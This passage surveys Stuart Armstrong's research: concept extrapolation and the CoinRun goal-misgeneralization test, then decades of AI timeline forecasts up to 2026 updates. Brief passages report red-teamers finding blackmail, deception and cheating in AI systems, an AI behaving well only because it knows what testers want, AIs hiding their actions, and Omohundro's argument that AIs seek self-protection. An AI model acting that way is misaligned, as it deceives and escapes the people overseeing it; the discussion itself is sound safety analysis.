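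Armstrong explained concept extrapolation at length to the researcher Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Physicists had a concept of energy before relativity and a slightly different one afterwards, which clearly developed from the first. Repainting a car raises the same kind of question, though a trivial one. Moral ideas can also expand, as when a declaration that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women. Sometimes one concept develops into several, as with "temperature", which now means both a quantity in physics and how hot a person feels.

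An AI trained on videos of happy people has to choose between several possible goals. Its designers want it to make people happy, but the goal that best fits its training is to produce videos of happy people, and a powerful AI with that goal might fill the universe with them. Armstrong suggests that the intended goal fits the training nearly as well. An AI that knows the world well will see that the videos show actual people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, a connection much easier to find than any link to share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If the AI lists several possible goals instead of settling on the first, the right one should be near the top, and the designers need only help it choose. Armstrong calls this a strong belief and adds, "I have not proven this result."

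Filan doubted that an AI could tell which changes in the world matter. Suppose someone has always wanted more money in the bank. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day. The evidence so far fits a person who will always want more money, but it also fits one who will want less once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong had suggested that an AI unsure between several goals could pursue a cautious mixture of them. Filan pointed out that this fails when the goals are opposites. If one goal gives an extra pound a value of 1 and the other gives it −1, the average is 0, so the AI places no value on extra money.

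Armstrong answered that sudden reversals are strange and that other strange possibilities, such as suddenly caring twice as much, would cancel them out. Filan asked how a program would know that these possibilities were equally likely. Armstrong appealed to simplicity, though he didn't want to rely on it too heavily, and to people's statements that they don't want their values to flip for no reason. He acknowledged that using such statements requires further assumptions about how they relate to people's values. Concept extrapolation therefore needs the same outside help as the earlier agenda. Armstrong told Filan that no theory shows it must succeed or must fail.

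### The coin at the end of the level

Aligned AI's main published test of concept extrapolation uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an AI player runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters move it, the AI keeps running to the right and usually ignores the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe this kind of failure as competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation after doing well in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen even when the designers state the goal perfectly. In CoinRun, for example, the AI gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin.

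Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a proprietary method called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. After ordinary training, their AI explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there. ACE compared these levels with the training levels and produced two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the AI pursued both goals. For another, a person looked at two pictures, one for each goal, and picked the right one. The researchers then tested the AIs on 50,000 new levels:

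| AI player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained AI | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the goal | 71.70% |

The simple rule does well because a player moving right often hits the coin by accident, so the gain over that rule matters more than the total. The standard AI beat the rule by 3.63 percentage points, and the best version of ACE beat it by 16.20. The best version also turned back for coins it had passed, while the standard AI kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

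This is a real improvement, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result. Even the best version missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also needed a person to choose the goal. Armstrong told AXRP that this was a stopgap and would not work for AIs much smarter than people. He considers it harder to get the right goal onto the list than to choose it from the list. ACE did get it onto the list, but in a game with two obvious candidates. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it would handle more candidates.

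Aligned AI has since published a test of a different kind of tool. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to screen requests to a chatbot. The filter blocked more than 99% of the disguised harmful requests, but it doesn't extrapolate concepts.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

*Smarter Than Us* treats stating human values as the hard part, because the AI it describes follows instructions literally. Language models have made that assumption look dated, since a current model asked to get someone out of a burning building will assume the person should come out alive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) took this ability as evidence against the older case for worrying about AI. He argued that if GPT-4 could judge everyday outcomes about as sensibly as most people, developers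 had a usable account of human values without anyone solving moral philosophy.

Barnett is right about ordinary requests, and the book was too pessimistic about them. But in older software, stating the goal correctly also gave it to the machine, whereas developers of language models train a system and then find out how it behaves. The AI in CoinRun had a perfectly stated reward and still learned to run past the coin. Better judgements about what people want would improve the reward, but would not by themselves prevent this. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the views of MIRI's researchers, still describes it as very likely that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals.

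An AI that understands people may still behave badly towards them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that researchers trying to provoke bad behaviour in AI systems have found blackmail, deception and cheating. Their results therefore don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour. But a model can understand what people want and still deceive them, and understanding them well can make deception easier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks problems are especially likely once AI systems become more powerful than people, because the systems could then do far more, including hiding their actions.

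In his synopsis of his November 2022 interview with Armstrong, Ford asks how anyone could check the values of an opaque system. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes that question harder to answer, because it applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown, including an AI. An AI that behaves well in a test may share its testers' values, or it may have other goals and behave well because it knows what the testers want to see.

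## Can anyone predict when human-level AI will arrive?

The time people have to solve these problems depends on how soon AI reaches human level. Researchers have published AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, since the 1950s. In 2012, two years before *Smarter Than Us* came out, Armstrong and MIRI researcher Kaj Sotala examined these forecasts and concluded that everyone, including experts, should be much less sure of their dates.

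### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled the database by searching the literature for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.

The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster named a year by which AI was 50% likely, Armstrong used that year. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a date thirty years away or a range with its midpoint at fifteen.

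The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were after 2100. There was more of a pattern in how far ahead people looked. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that forecasters prefer to predict AI that far ahead. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career.

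They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is poor support for the theory. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, also offers little support. If the theory were right, older people would predict much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was almost zero (−0.017).

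### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded how a forecaster had reached a date. Experts who relied on unexplained intuition were counted as experts, but those who gave an argument could be counted as non-experts. Five people, including I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

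Armstrong then divided the forecasters again by the work they did. "AGI researchers" work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but this doesn't show which of them knows best. AGI researchers may be optimistic because they understand the problem, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimistic. There are also few predictions to compare. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, 65 remained, and AGI researchers had made only 13 of them since 2000. People who volunteer predictions in public may not be typical either, as surveys of similar people gave dates about a decade later.

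The paper also compared the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 with the whole set, and found much the same spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this doesn't follow, because failed predictions are mostly short ones. If one person in 2000 expected AI in ten years and another in thirty, only the first had failed by 2012. So if the failed predictions look like the whole set, recent predictions must have become shorter than the old ones.

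A direct comparison supports the original worry better. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, as if forecasters had learned nothing in between. But a sensible forecaster could also produce this pattern. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in each year will always say that it has an even chance of arriving within about 23 years, so their predicted date gets a year later with each year that passes without AI.

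### Why experience does not help

Armstrong had reasons to expect poor forecasts before he looked at any. Research by the psychologist James Shanteau shows that experts do well when they face the same task repeatedly, quickly learn whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicted human-level AI in 1970 got no useful feedback for decades and had no agreed list of the steps that would lead there.

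Armstrong (2012) distinguished "grind" from "insight" in *How We're Predicting AI*, his talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit. Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, such as making the next Michael Bay film, and past films show roughly how long that takes. Insight requires a new idea. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, and nobody could predict when it would be proved.

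He complained that many forecasters were predicting insight but treated it as grind. They used Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, to estimate when computers would match the brain, then predicted AI for that year. The growth in computing was predictable, but they skipped the question of how anyone would make a fast computer intelligent.

Armstrong thought the best timelines were for whole-brain emulation, scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. That project has steps whose progress can be measured. Even so, when his colleague Anders Sandberg simulated when it might arrive under three scenarios, the possible dates covered the whole century. Armstrong argued that other forecasts should be at least as uncertain. When an audience member asked for his own forecast, he gave an 80% range of "something like 5 to 100 years", or 2017 to 2112.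 He wanted people to allow for AI coming sooner than expected as well as later.

Ford is more definite, arguing that AI will surpass people within the lifetime of someone who is now a young adult. For a twenty-year-old who lives to eighty, that is within sixty years. Because he expects explosive progress, one slow decade would be only weak evidence against his prediction.

### Five famous predictions

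*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers five cases in detail. The first is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in one summer. They were badly wrong, even though they included some of the world's leading computer experts and had divided the problem sensibly.

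Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, did much better. In 1965 he predicted that the field's early successes would lead to grand claims and then to disappointment, partly because computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he also suggested that digital computers were already near their limit. An observer in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, so Armstrong and colleagues doubt that reputation helps much in choosing between forecasters.

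Kurzweil gave the researchers their best chance to measure a forecaster's accuracy, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. They split these into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. Of the statements they judged, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. They were less impressed by reviews that Kurzweil himself had commissioned, one of which gave him 102 out of 108. They advised readers to trust his model of steady growth in computing more than his judgement.

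The other two cases were arguments that gave no dates. John Searle used his "Chinese room" thought experiment to argue that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. He set no limit on what such a machine could do, but his doubts about the AI of his day implied that programs built from labelled symbols would fail outside their small test worlds, and they did. Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess computer would try to protect itself and acquire resources if it were clever enough. Armstrong and colleagues found this much more convincing as a warning that AIs could behave this way than as a claim that they must do so.

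### Asking about the past

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed asking experts about past progress, which they might be better able to judge. He asked people with twenty years' experience how far their own part of AI had come towards human ability in that time. He and several colleagues put it at 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates.

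His question avoids the lack of feedback because it asks about the past twenty years, which experts have seen. But the answer depends on how they measure distance. Suppose someone's savings of $1,000 double every two years. After ten years they have $32,000, about 3% of the way to $1 million. At the average pace of those ten years, saving the rest would take over 300 years, but if the savings keep doubling, they will pass $1 million in ten more years.

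The answer also depends on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's method to a 2016 survey of AI researchers and got 36 years using all the answers, but 142 using only those from people who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield. Two-thirds of those surveyed thought progress was speeding up. Also in 2016, one of Hanson's experts told him that language research had come 10% of the way in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would have taken another 180 years, but language models were writing fluent prose within a few years. Hanson's view has not changed much, and in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he said that general AI would probably not arrive until 2150.

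### The forecasts of 2026

In an online discussion of the 2012 paper, also titled *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, a reader suggested that experts might be settling on a date around 2040. This could be tested by checking whether they still gave that date in the 2020s. Many have since moved their dates earlier. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 a year before. The expected wait had fallen from 38 years to 24, which is within the range where older predictions clustered. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson distrusts such dates because people give different ones when the question is worded differently.

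The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, have moved further. According to its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the views of its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, implied a date of about 2070 when he held them in 2018, and 2050 by early 2020. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029, and his was the earliest forecast among them. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI that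 autumn, from 2031 to about 2028.

These forecasters get far more feedback than Armstrong's did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Reviewers had graded Kurzweil's predictions, but Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own and found they had been too optimistic. Surveys now also include smaller milestones that people can check. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI became good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, when experts had expected it to, but could explain its moves in a computer game four years earlier than they had expected.

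They also break the problem into parts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) first estimate when AI will be able to take over a company's programming. One of their methods starts with how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how long this gain takes to double and continue the trend, so that engineers go from working 1.5 times as fast to 2, then 3, then 5 times. An earlier method used the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough to replace the programmers.

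The November forecast depends heavily on one measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. It combined many test results into a single score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

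That is a measurement of something earlier forecasters could only imagine, but it is imprecise. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration for AI to have caused. METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but removed the evidence for this from the public version of its report.

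Forecasters also have to infer from such a speed-up when a laboratory will need no human researchers. Armstrong criticised the Moore's law forecasters for skipping this kind of step. The step is much smaller now, because forecasters look at how much AI speeds up its own development instead of at the speed of a chip, but no one has yet seen a laboratory work without human researchers.

### If a forecast from 2012 comes true

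A person in 2012 who thought AI was 15 to 25 years away expected it between 2027 and 2037. The median date among the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected was 2030. If human-level AI arrives around then, many of those forecasters will have been right.

Forecasters seem to have followed a rule of predicting that AI is 15 to 25 years away, and it would be a mistake to credit the rule if a prediction comes true. It gave 1977–1987 in 1962, 1987–1997 in 1972, and 2007–2017 in 1992. Whatever year AI arrives, anyone who used the rule 15 to 25 years earlier will have been right, and everyone who used it before them will have been wrong, so a correct prediction wouldn't show skill. A forecaster who had predicted a long wait in 1962 and a short one in 2012, for reasons that others could check, would have given better evidence of it.

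Kurzweil would deserve more credit, since he has kept to 2029 as the date by which a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. He risks being proved wrong, which a forecaster who moves the date back every year avoids. Lifland and colleagues have taken a bigger risk by naming 2027. They will know by the end of that year whether they were right, unless the AI companies slow down on purpose and leave the forecast untested.
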